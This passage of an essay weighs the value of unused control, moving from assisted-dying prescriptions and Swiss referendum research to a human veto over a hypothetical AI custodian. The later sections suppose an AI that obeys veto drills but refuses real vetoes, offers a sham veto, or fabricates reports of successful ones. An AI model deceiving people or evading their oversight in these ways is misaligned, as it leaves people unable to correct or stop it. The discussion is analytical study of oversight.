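*The Razor's Edge of Timing* (2024), the most detailed account from patients, is based on interviews with seven people aged 58 to 94 who had prescriptions. Most felt relief. One woman, Cheryl, said that taking the drug went against her spiritual beliefs, and that it was "really key" that she didn't have to use it.

But having the option also took effort. Patients must take the drug themselves, so anyone who waits too long may lose the mental or physical ability to do it. All seven watched their bodies for signs that the time was near, which a woman called Nancy described as "a crazy dance". They feared both dying too soon and missing their chance. The claustrophobic students who could open a window only if they had to faced a milder version of this problem.

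A sample of seven people, all white and mostly well connected to the health system, can't show how common either feeling is. Much of this research also involved an advocacy group, Compassion & Choices, which helped pay for the interviews, convened the committee that wrote the clinical criteria, and put Ganzini's team in touch with most of their participants.

An unused lethal drug can also endanger other people, unlike an unused stop button. *Should self-administered voluntary assisted dying be supervised?* describes a couple in Queensland, Australia, who were both hospitalized with COVID-19 while one spouse's lethal drug was at their home. That spouse became unable to swallow and gave up the plan to take it. The other spouse, who had gone home, took the drug and died.

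Another objection concerns patients who never wanted the option. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that a right to die can harm people even if they use it wisely or not at all. He compared it to a dinner invitation. Once invited, a person can stay at home only by declining, and may have to give a reason. Similarly, someone who is offered death can no longer just go on living, because other people may see their survival as a choice and ask them to justify it. Stith (2011) adds that relatives and carers may be upset with a dying person who refuses what they see as the sensible course.

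Velleman suggested that doctors might have permission to help patients die without patients having a right to demand it. Oregon's law partly does this, since doctors can refuse. But the law is public, and public knowledge of the option is enough for Velleman's problem to arise. An essay on the website of the medical journal BMJ argues, by contrast, that the option is good even for people who don't want it, because knowing about it changes the character of their choices.

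The evidence so far hardly tests Velleman's claim. Doctors recorded a fear of being a burden on family or carers for 40% of the people who died from the drug in Oregon in 2025, but sick people can have that fear without any such law, and the fear doesn't show that anyone pressured them. The interviewed patients mostly felt pressure against using the drug, and some hid their plans from relatives who might disapprove. But they had all already asked for the drug. Velleman's worry is about patients who qualify and never ask, and neither the interviews nor the state's figures include them.

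## Swiss referendum rights and life satisfaction

Swiss citizens can strike down a law their parliament has passed, but they rarely do. According to the Swiss Parliament, an optional referendum takes place if 50,000 voters sign a petition or if eight of the 26 cantons (states) ask for one. The law then needs a majority of the votes cast.

Voters first used this power in 1875, the year after it entered the constitution. On one day that May, they upheld a law on civil status and marriage, which 50.97% supported, and rejected a law on voting rights, which 49.43% supported, according to the ballot database Swissvotes. Most laws take effect without such a vote. *Politik* (2019), a leaflet from the Federal Statistical Office (BFS), reports 188 of these votes up to 2019, or about 1.3 a year.

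Some petitions also fail. Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, records one successful petition in 2010 and one in 2011. Three succeeded in 2012, but petitions against tax treaties with Germany, Austria and Britain fell about 1,400 to 3,200 signatures short.

### A shared power that can work without a vote

A single citizen has almost no control over a law by Maier and Seligman's definition, because one signature changes the outcome only if the petition would otherwise have stopped at 49,999. Citizens have control as a group, but each has to rely on thousands of others to act.

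Referendum rights can also change laws without anyone using them. Fischer (2005), in *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society*, a doctoral thesis at the University of St. Gallen, describes the argument that these rights act as a "credible threat", because politicians who expect a challenge write laws closer to what the voter in the middle of the political range wants. In the noise experiments, by contrast, an unpressed button did not change the noise. Citizens with strong referendum rights might be happier because they get better laws, and the same could be true of people who shared a veto over an AI custodian. Any test of whether the right itself makes people happier has to separate that effect from the right's effect on policy.

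### Frey and Stutzer's survey

Swiss cantons make many of their own decisions on schools, welfare and policing, and each has its own referendum rules. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (1999), the economists Frey and Stutzer used these differences between cantons to test whether political rights make people happier. *The Economic Journal* published the paper in 2000.

They analysed the answers of 6,134 residents whom other researchers had interviewed in 1992 for a study of poverty. The interviewers asked, "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?", and people answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.2, and 29% chose 10, or "completely satisfied". The question is about life in general, so the answers can't show whether people felt less stressed by politics.

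Frey and Stutzer then scored each canton on four rights: to propose a change to the cantonal constitution, to propose a law, to challenge a law, and to challenge new spending. A canton got a low score for a right if citizens needed many signatures or had little time to collect them, or if they could challenge only large amounts of spending. Each score ran from 1 (hard to use) to 6 (easy to use), and the index is their unweighted average. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft highest, at 5.69.

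After allowing for age, income, employment and other personal circumstances, one extra point on the index went with a 2.8 percentage point rise in the share of people who were completely satisfied. The difference for Basel-Landschaft compared with Geneva was 11 points. Moving from the lowest income group to the next made about as much difference as one point on the index, and unemployment lowered the share by 21 points.

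The survey was large, but it covered only 26 cantons, and everyone in a canton has the same rights. When Frey and Stutzer allowed for this, the t-value for the index fell from 5.1 to 3.1, which is still significant. They also argued that satisfied people had not created the rights, because citizens had fought for them in the nineteenth century and the ranking of the cantons had changed little since 1970. This makes it unlikely that happiness caused the rights, but something older, such as a canton's culture, could have caused both.

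Of the four rights, the right to challenge a law is closest to an unused stop button, and it had the weakest link with satisfaction. Its coefficient was 0.042, just short of the usual standard of significance, compared with 0.072 for the right to propose a law. Frey and Stutzer concluded that being able to put new questions on the agenda was especially important, but the difference between the two coefficients could be due to chance. The scores also treat a compulsory referendum, in which a law goes to a vote automatically, as the easiest kind to obtain, so some cantons with top scores for challenging laws may be places where people often vote on laws rather than hold a veto in reserve.

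### Comparing citizens with foreigners

Referendum rights might raise life satisfaction by bringing policies closer to what people want. They might also provide what Frey and Stutzer call procedural utility, the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, whatever the decision is.

The study compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents to separate the effect of having a vote from the effect of the policies themselves. A foreigner in Basel-Landschaft lives under the same cantonal policies as a Swiss neighbour but generally cannot vote on them. The foreigners are rather like the yoked partners in a shock experiment, who receive the same shocks as the other participants but cannot stop them.

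Among the 5,391 Swiss citizens, an extra point on the index raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points. Among the 743 foreigners it raised the share by 1.0 point, which was not distinguishable from zero. Frey and Stutzer credited the foreigners' gain to better policies and the remaining 2.4 points, about two-thirds of the citizens' gain, to procedural utility.

The comparison is clever, but the evidence is weak. A clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another do not show that the effect differs between them, especially when one group is seven times as large. Frey and Stutzer tested the difference directly, and it was not significant even at the 10% level (t = −1.70, where they required an absolute value of at least 1.81).

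The foreigners were not randomly assigned to cantons. Many had moved for work, and some may have expected to leave again. Voters might also choose policies that suit citizens better than foreigners, in which case foreigners would gain less even if nobody cared about having a say. Frey and Stutzer found no sign that citizens used their rights to exploit foreigners, but policies can favour one group without harming the other.

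They also offered a second interpretation of the same numbers. Cantons with strong rights might happen to have other pleasant features that the survey did not measure. If those features pleased citizens and foreigners equally, the foreigners' 1.0 point would measure their effect, and the whole effect of the rights would be 2.4 points.

On either reading, the comparison can't show the value of a right that goes unused, because many citizens use it. On average, 45% of Swiss voters took part in the national ballots of the five years up to 2019, according to the BFS leaflet. A better test would compare foreigners with citizens who never vote, but they probably differ from other citizens in many ways, and some may have stopped voting because they were unhappy.

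### Rights or language?

German-speaking cantons generally give their citizens stronger rights than French-speaking ones. On the 1992 index, the 19 mainly German-speaking cantons scored between 3.40 and 5.69, and the six mainly French-speaking ones between 1.75 and 3.71. With so little overlap, it is hard to separate the effect of rights from that of other differences between the two regions. German and French speakers may even understand the survey question differently. Fischer notes that satisfaction and happiness are quite different, particularly to German speakers.

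Frey and Stutzer checked whether language region explained the link between referendum rights and life satisfaction. People in French-speaking cantons were less satisfied, but most of that difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for the weaker rights there. The effect of the rights hardly changed when language was included. Ticino, the one Italian-speaking canton, was an exception, with weak rights but unusually satisfied residents.

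Sousa-Poza, Dorn and two colleagues (2008) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* and got a different result. They used the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same people year after year, and accounted more carefully for language and religion. For example, they considered the language people spoke at home, which matters in a canton such as Fribourg, where some people speak French and others German. Once they allowed for language, they found no robust link between rights and life satisfaction. Fischer, a member of the same team, also found no robust link in the interviews from 2000 to 2002.

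In a comparison of 28 countries, *Is It Culture or Democracy?* (2006), Dorn, Fischer and colleagues from the same team did find that people in more democratic countries were happier, even after allowing for income, language and religion. The link was stronger in countries with a long democratic tradition. All the Swiss cantons are very democratic by international standards, so a difference of a few thousand in the signatures required for a referendum may be too small to affect anyone's happiness. But democracies also differ from other countries in their courts, police and newspapers, so we can learn little from the comparison about the value of a veto.

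### Having the right and using it

*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) is the study closest to the question of unused control. It uses a 2006 survey in which 5,565 people rated, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they were with their lives and with how democracy worked in Switzerland.

They measured the rights available in each canton with the same index as before, and the use of those rights by the number of cantonal ballots a year, which ranged from 0.6 to 11.5. The two were weakly correlated (0.29), and the correlation could be due to chance. Geneva, for example, had the weakest rights but was among the cantons with the most popular initiatives between 1990 and 2005.

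The table shows the estimated change in each rating, adjusted first only for personal circumstances such as age and income, and then also for various combinations of a canton's language, religion and finances.

| Change in the canton | Also allowing for language, religion and finances? | Life satisfaction | Satisfaction with democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights one point stronger | No | +0.09 | +0.06 |
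| Rights one point stronger | Yes | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| One more ballot a year | No | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| One more ballot a year | Yes | About −0.01 | +0.01 to +0.04 |

Only the first row supports the idea that rights make people more satisfied with their lives, and the effect there is modest. Going from the weakest rights to the strongest would raise life satisfaction by about 0.36 points out of 10. After adjusting for other features of a canton, the same change would raise it by at most about 0.1 points, and the uncertainty is larger than the estimate.

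That result is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. The correlation between rights and the share of German speakers was 0.82, so about two-thirds of the variation in rights is shared with language (0.82² = 0.67). Only the remaining third can be used to test rights separately, which by itself widens the margin of error by about 75%. In most of the models, the likely range runs from a small negative effect almost up to the original +0.09. An effect of zero fits the data best, but 26 cantons are too few to settle whether rights have an effect.

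Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter explain the disappearance differently. They think earlier studies mistook satisfaction with democracy for satisfaction with life, because people who are content with one tend to be slightly more content with the other. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the link between direct democracy and happiness vanishes once the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy. But the +0.09 in the table comes from a model that already includes both ratings, and it shrank only when they added language and the other features of the canton.

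The ballots themselves seem to have affected satisfaction with democracy. In several of the models, it was higher in cantons with more ballots, and going from one ballot a year to 12 would raise it by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. In this study, satisfaction was therefore associated with using the rights rather than having them, which is the opposite of what the unused stop button would suggest. A bachelor's dissertation, summarised for a general audience in Rey's *Democracy gives more satisfaction even if not used*, reached the reverse conclusion, but its effects were no longer statistically significant after allowing for other factors.

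The number of ballots is also a poor measure of whether citizens want to use a veto. If politicians in a canton with strong rights avoid laws that voters would reject, there may be few petitions and ballots because the veto works so well. The number doesn't show whether a particular person took part, since someone can live among active petitioners for years without signing anything.

The survey casts some doubt on the comparison with foreigners as well. Foreigners rated Swiss democracy about half a point higher than citizens did, although most of them could not vote, and rated their own lives about 0.4 points lower. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter suggest that people outside the process have a simpler and more positive picture of it. In Jura and Neuchâtel, the two cantons that let foreigners vote on cantonal matters, they found lower satisfaction with democracy and little difference between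 Swiss and foreign residents. Both cantons are French-speaking, so this may again be an effect of region.

### Paying to keep a decision

Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that people want the right to decide. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value making a decision apart from any benefit it brings them. Someone may keep a decision only because they expect to choose well. But if they keep a decision worth 10 francs to them when handing it to someone else would bring an equally safe 12, they are giving up 2 francs to decide for themselves. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what the rights could earn them.

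The price people will pay for a right shows how much they want it, not how they feel once they have it. In another paper, Frey and Stutzer similarly describe reported well-being as a broader concept than the utility economists infer from choices. Preferences and feelings can differ, as they did for Boerstra's volunteers, who mostly preferred controlling their own fans but were no more comfortable when they did.

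People may also pay to keep a decision for reasons that have little to do with stress. They may distrust the person who would otherwise decide, or dislike taking orders, and still feel more nervous once the decision is theirs, as in some of Burger's cases of unwelcome control. Participants who pay also normally go on to make the decision, so the price reflects the value of using control at least as much as the value of having it without using it.

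Experimenters could connect the two kinds of evidence by asking volunteers, before a session of loud noise, what they would pay for a stop button. To encourage honest answers, they could require a few volunteers to buy the button at their stated price, then give free buttons to a random half of the rest. Willingness to pay would be a useful guide to relief if the buttons helped the people who had offered the most and did little for the others, but not if they helped everyone about equally or helped only people who had offered nothing.

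## A human veto over an AI custodian

Bartling and colleagues' volunteers gave up small sums to keep a decision in their own hands. An AI custodian would instead offer to make people healthier, richer and safer than they could make themselves, in return for control over the decisions that govern their lives. People who accepted might still want the power to overrule it, even if they never expected to use it. Nobody has lived under such an arrangement, so the evidence comes from imagined futures, surveys, and experiments with much simpler software.

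### Imagined custodians

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve ways the future might go after very capable AI arrives. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute. The one closest to the noise experiments is "protector god", in which an all-powerful AI makes people as happy as it can but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people approve. In "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some people around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In all three futures, nobody seems able to overrule the AI, so the differences in how people feel must come from how it treats them and what they believe.

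In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and govern it well, and that human labour has become obsolete. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the people in this world have "full eternal control" of the AI. They therefore have a working veto. Bostrom is concerned with what might still be missing from their lives. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) calls this an "existentialist" threat, as opposed to the existential threat of AI killing everyone.

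*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which companies and governments replace people with AI bit by bit because AI does the work better or more cheaply. There is no takeover and no single custodian. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Citizens keep their formal power but lose most of their influence. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

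Hardly anyone argues outright that feeling in control would be enough for people to live well. But hedonists are committed to something close to it, because they think that how well a life goes depends only on how good its experiences feel. Jeremy Bentham was a hedonist, and Roger Crisp has defended a version of hedonism more recently. If a sham veto kept someone as calm as a real one would for their whole life, and they never found out, a hedonist would have to say that they lost nothing.

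Kulveit and colleagues disagree, arguing that losing the ability to direct resources towards their own ends would be an enormous loss for people even if their quality of life did not fall. Bostrom raises a different doubt with a scenario in which people have real control but may still lack a purpose.

#### Good service and the feeling of control

The evidence suggests that good service alone doesn't make people feel in control, so an AI custodian that provided for people well might still need to offer them a veto. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports a survey of 153 chatbot users, whose satisfaction averaged 4.22 and whose sense of control averaged 3.33. The two ratings were only moderately correlated (0.32). The result also suggests that people can be satisfied without feeling much in control, at least when the stakes are as low as they usually are with a chatbot.

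Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found a similar split in a survey experiment with 1,198 British adults. Each person read three short descriptions of how the state handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some, officials did the work, and in others, AI did the routine part with clear benefits. The AI descriptions raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also raised people's sense that they were losing control of it, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

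### A veto that works and costs little

Suppose anyone could cancel a decision that affected them just by asking, and the custodian would still provide everything else. For this veto to calm people who never used it, they would have to believe that the custodian would obey and that they could recognise a decision bad enough to cancel.

#### Being allowed to adjust an algorithm

The best-known experiments on overruling a machine are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more for better predictions. They could rely on their own predictions or a statistical model's, and they knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

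In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. 76% chose it when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely. The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
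|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People chose the model before they had adjusted anything, so the prospect of control was enough to persuade them. But they then used that control, which makes this weaker evidence about a veto that people never use.

The table is hard to reconcile with the minimax hypothesis. Being able to move a forecast by 2 points gives hardly any protection when the forecast is off by 40, so a wish to limit the worst case can't explain why 2 points attracted nearly as many people as 10. They seem to have wanted some say in the forecast and to have cared little about how much. A custodian could presumably offer this while giving up very little control.

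In the third study, with 818 people, some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the first round, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied, and equally so whether their adjustments were limited to 10 points or unlimited. When everyone then chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to accept the model's predictions unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Being able to adjust the forecasts apparently made some people more willing to give up that option. However, the people who could not adjust them made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they never learned how badly they predicted.

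*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites studies in which people whose only role was to correct a system's errors underrated its accuracy and trusted it less. Other studies found that more control meant more mental effort. A veto that had people check every decision for mistakes might therefore worry them more than having no veto. Burger thought this was one way control could backfire.

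People want a say over decisions made by human agents as well as by machines. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), people could delegate decisions to an AI agent and to a human one. They delegated too few to either, even when they knew both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. This suggests they were protecting their own right to decide more than avoiding AI.

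#### A right of appeal against an AI

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, come closer to unused control, because nobody in their experiment could use the rights on offer. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified people, and what rights they gave applicants.

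People were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if applicants had the right to have a person review a rejection, and 13 points more likely if applicants had the right to ask for a human evaluation from the start. An independent check for bias, which no applicant could request personally, raised the likelihood by only 7 points. Having a person make the decision after seeing the AI's suggestions raised it by 29 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

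Applicants valued a right of appeal the same, to within 3 percentage points, whether the AI wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the AI made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think that people may value such a right partly because it shows them respect. The minimax hypothesis would also predict this result, because the worst outcome for an applicant is a wrongful rejection that nobody will review, which is equally bad however many others suffer it.

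The choices were hypothetical, and the rights were free to use. The descriptions didn't include how well an appeal would work, so some people may have doubted it would help with a system that made many mistakes. The experiment also measured which system people preferred, not how anxious they would feel under it. Even the best system rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so the results can't show whether people would still want an appeal against a custodian that almost never made mistakes.

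#### Knowing when to use it

A veto is of little use to someone who cannot tell which decisions to cancel. The European Union's AI Act addresses this in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which single out automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of ten men and ten women who apply for a job. An AI picks four of the men and three of the women for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer can see these numbers but may have to use their own discretion to decide whether the result is unfair. If overseers can't agree on what counts as a bad outcome, it is hard to tell whether one of them deferred too much to the machine.

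The custodian's decisions would be harder to judge than a list of seven names. Someone who could not tell a bad economic plan from a good one might still expect a bad outcome despite having a working veto, because they could not be sure of using it in time.

#### Checking it without using it

Like the people with the noise button, people who had never used their veto would have to rely on what someone told them about it, and the people best placed to know are not very reassuring. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes four guardrails for the agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and that they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Another would let independent experts check how developers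 manage the risks.

Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Experts who inspected an AI custodian with today's methods therefore could not promise that it would obey a human veto.

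Officials could also test the veto with drills, cancelling small decisions chosen at random and publishing what happened. If all *n* drills work, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 30 successful drills would put it below 10% and 300 below 1%. But this holds only if the drills resemble real vetoes. A custodian that could recognise a drill might obey all 300 and then refuse a real veto that conflicted with its goals, and the decisions people would most need to cancel are also the hardest to rehearse.

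#### The first attempt

If the first real attempt to use the veto succeeded, the person who made it would know firsthand that it worked, and other people would hear about it. Swiss voters got this kind of proof in 1875.

A successful veto can still be a mistake. In the first round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who could freely adjust the forecasts made larger errors than people who could not adjust them. The researchers recommend limiting how far people can adjust an algorithm. That makes sense for forecasts, but limiting a custodian's veto in the same way would prevent people from stopping a disastrous decision.

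### A veto that costs people what the AI provides

Cancelling one decision might mean losing much of what the custodian does. It may have planned the power supply, hospitals and food deliveries together, so changing one plan disrupts the others. Or the only veto may be a switch that turns the whole system off.

Suppose a household's life is worth 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 under the custodian and would be worth 50 without it. Using the veto would then lower the household's score by 30 points, so it makes sense only against a decision that would lower the score by more than that. The custodian can take up to 30 points from the household without provoking a veto. If people then lose the skills to run things themselves, life without the custodian might fall to 20, and the veto would protect them only against losses of more than 60 points, even though the law that grants it had not changed.

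Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect this decline. Once people think that AI will soon take over a kind of work, they and their employers have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes AI more likely to take it over. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, a review of Bostrom's book, suggests that doing the work oneself could become hard to justify in private life too. If an AI nanny would raise a child better than the parents could, parents who did the job themselves would always be doing the child some harm.

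People may lose less than it seems by vetoing an AI custodian, because they don't value tasks only for their results. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would hand over to AI agents, found that people also consider the value of doing an activity themselves. A parent who sends the nanny away loses some quality of care but gains time with the child. This kind of benefit matters for cooking and bedtime stories, but much less for surgery or running the electricity grid.

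A veto that people would lose a lot by using could calm them only if they believed that life without the custodian would be bearable, or at least better than the worst it might do to them. In the terms of the earlier worked example, people would lose so much by pressing the button that having it may give no relief.

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to this kind of dependence by adding to some descriptions of AI's benefits a warning that the state might come to rely on AI too heavily and lose its own expertise. Among people who read these descriptions, the sense of losing control averaged 5.43 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 when officials did the work, and the share who felt a lack of control rose from 45% to 82%. Trust in government was also lower than when officials did the work, even though the descriptions included AI's benefits.

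That is a large effect for one paragraph of text, but two other versions, which said that people could not fully challenge the AI's decisions or could not see how it made them, had almost the same effect. Any worrying paragraph about AI might have had a similar effect, and the researchers did not test one unrelated to control. They also did not describe a system that people could switch off with tolerable consequences, so the experiment shows that dependence alarms people but not that being able to switch the system off would calm them.

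People could test a disruptive veto without using it by rehearsing life without the custodian. A town could run its own water supply for a week each year, or a hospital could have some surgeons keep operating. The rehearsals would show how disruptive the veto would be, and would make it less disruptive by keeping people in practice. But they would be expensive, and competition would discourage them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to those that give it up.

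People would probably first use the veto during a crisis, when they most needed the custodian's help. The veto would take effect, shortages would follow, and many people might then demand the custodian back. People would learn that the veto works and that they would not want to use it again. The custodian would learn this too, and would have less reason to heed the next threat. By contrast, the threat of a referendum is credible in Switzerland because voters who reject a law keep their government and live much as before.

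### A veto that does nothing

In the "protector god" scenario, people feel that they control their destiny but cannot overrule the AI. A custodian could produce the same feeling by giving people a formal veto that it never intended to obey, but they would have to believe in this veto as firmly as in a real one.

#### Empty without being disconnected

A working veto can still be worthless. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI that advises managers, applies the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A system that lists the options can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision.

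Suppose the custodian's goal is to build over a park, and all three plans it offers would do so. People veto the first and get the second. By Maier and Seligman's definition, they have control over which plan goes ahead, because their veto changes it, but not over whether the park survives, because its chances are the same whether or not they use the veto. Someone who used this veto several times would have good evidence that it worked, even though it never improved the park's chances.

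European Union data protection law already gives people a narrow veto over machines, a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means. Many decisions fall outside it because they are not solely automated. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an earlier version of this right as a "dead letter". That version went largely unused for years, but this is weak evidence about whether an unused right calms people, since most of those it covered had probably never heard of it.

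#### Checking a sham

Methods for checking that a veto works would be less useful here, because the custodian could interfere with them. It could obey every drill and still refuse a real veto. If it also ran the news and the courts, it could invent reports of other people's successful vetoes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions may be too complex for people to review, and that any review may depend on AI. People could avoid these problems only by keeping part of the system independent of the custodian, such as engineers who understood the machinery or a separate AI with no stake in the result.

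A shared veto would be even harder to test. If it took 50,000 signatures, one person who signed and saw nothing happen could not tell whether the veto was fake or too few others had signed. A fake shared veto might go undetected for decades, particularly if the custodian governed well enough that petitions rarely came close to the required number.

#### The first attempt at using a sham

When somebody tried to use a sham veto, the custodian could refuse openly, invent an excuse, or give way. Giving way on small matters would keep people believing that the veto worked, much as shorter shocks kept Geer's volunteers believing they had control. But a veto that the custodian honours only when it has no objection is partly real, so people would be deceived only about the decisions that matter most.

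If the AI openly refused a veto, it would probably hurt people more than never having been offered one. Office workers who find out that a thermostat is a dummy may stop trusting their managers, and the monkeys that lost control over noise became more aggressive. Both cases are much milder than discovering that one has lived for years under a power that cannot be overruled. People would likely react with anger or dread, but how long either would last is a guess.

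If a sham veto would certainly fail once it was discovered, its value can also be compared with that of a real veto. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a veto gives people one unit of calm each year, and that each year there is a 5% chance that somebody tries the sham and exposes it. The sham would last 20 years on average and give people 20 units of calm. If its discovery caused 30 units of distress, it would on average do more harm than good, even judged only by how people feel.

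### What measures of stress leave out

Suppose a sham veto were never exposed, and people who believed in it had the same blood pressure, persistence and mood as people with a real one. Several philosophers would say the deceived people were still worse off.

#### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone in it might think they were writing a great novel or making a friend when they were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If so, something matters besides how a life feels from the inside.

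People with a sham veto have the experience of governing themselves without doing so. But the comparison overstates their loss, since their friends, meals and work are real and only their belief about one power is false. It fits the "protector god" scenario better, because people there are wrong about who directs their whole society.

People may also refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine mainly because they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When the description said little about the life waiting outside, about half wanted to stay. That weakens Nozick's appeal to what most people would choose, though the other half were willing to leave a familiar life for a real one.

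#### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks this slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and only the master's good nature prevents it. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has that kind of power over you. The slave might sleep well and have normal stress hormone levels, but Pettit's objection is to the relationship between master and slave, so no measurement of the slave alone could answer it.

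In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that people's control over their government must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. Even a veto that works might not satisfy him, because a custodian far more powerful than the people it serves might honour every veto and still be free to stop. Until now, governments that ignored their citizens have risked taxpayers, soldiers and officials refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that AI would remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If it did, a veto would work only as long as the custodian chose to honour it.

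If its designers have succeeded, an AI designed to obey is arguably unlike a master, because it could not simply change its mind. But the AI Security Institute says nobody can yet reliably prove that designers have succeeded with more powerful systems.

Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject Pettit's account of the slave. They think the probability of interference limits freedom, not the mere possibility of it. On their view, a slave whose master is almost certain never to interfere is nearly as free as anyone else in that respect, though few real masters have been so reliable. Likewise, a custodian with a long and well-tested record of obedience would leave people largely free even if nothing forced it to obey. A sham veto would fail by this standard too, because the custodian is certain to refuse the first veto it objects to.

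#### The wrong of deceiving people

A sham veto works only if people believe it is real, and many people think it is wrong to deceive someone about an important matter, even if the deception benefits that person. Experimenters who use fake dials and switches normally explain the deception at the end of the session. A custodian could never do so without destroying the calm the lie was meant to create.

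The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed in *Lying* (1978) that people who want to justify a lie should ask whether they could defend it in public. Supporters of a sham veto could not defend it to the people it is meant to calm. They might instead ask those people to agree in advance to a general policy, as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. But people who knew their veto might be a sham would trust it less and so get less relief from it.

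Deception also affects what people do, because citizens who think they can stop a bad decision later will let it pass now and see no need to build another safeguard. Their calm may lead them to make a serious mistake that tests of mood or persistence would not detect.

### The reply that calm still counts

A defender of felt control can accept all these objections and still say that calm has some value. Nozick's argument, if it succeeds, shows that something besides experience matters, which leaves room for experience to matter too. Pettit can accept that a slave who sleeps well is better off than one who lies awake. Suppose two neighbours live under a custodian that will never obey either of them. One believes the veto works, and the other knows it is a sham and worries every night. The custodian treats them identically and dominates them equally, yet the first neighbour seems better off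 in at least one way.

Calm matters most to people who cannot change their situation. Few would call a dying patient's comfort in an unused prescription worthless because the disease will take its course anyway. If people had permanently lost control of AI, the comforting but false belief that they still had a veto might be one of the few good things left to them.

How much calm a veto would bring is uncertain. Most of the experiments with an unpressed button lasted an hour or two, and the Swiss surveys have conflicting results on whether stronger rights help at all. Defending a sham veto therefore means accepting a permanent deception for a benefit that nobody has shown to last a week.

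Worry can also be useful, because worried people are more likely to organise a protest. The claustrophobic students with an unused window kept a mistaken fear. People with a sham veto would instead keep a mistaken confidence, which is more dangerous when the threat is real. Kulveit and colleagues think that growing prosperity could hide the loss of human influence while there is still time to act. A reassuring veto could hide it too.

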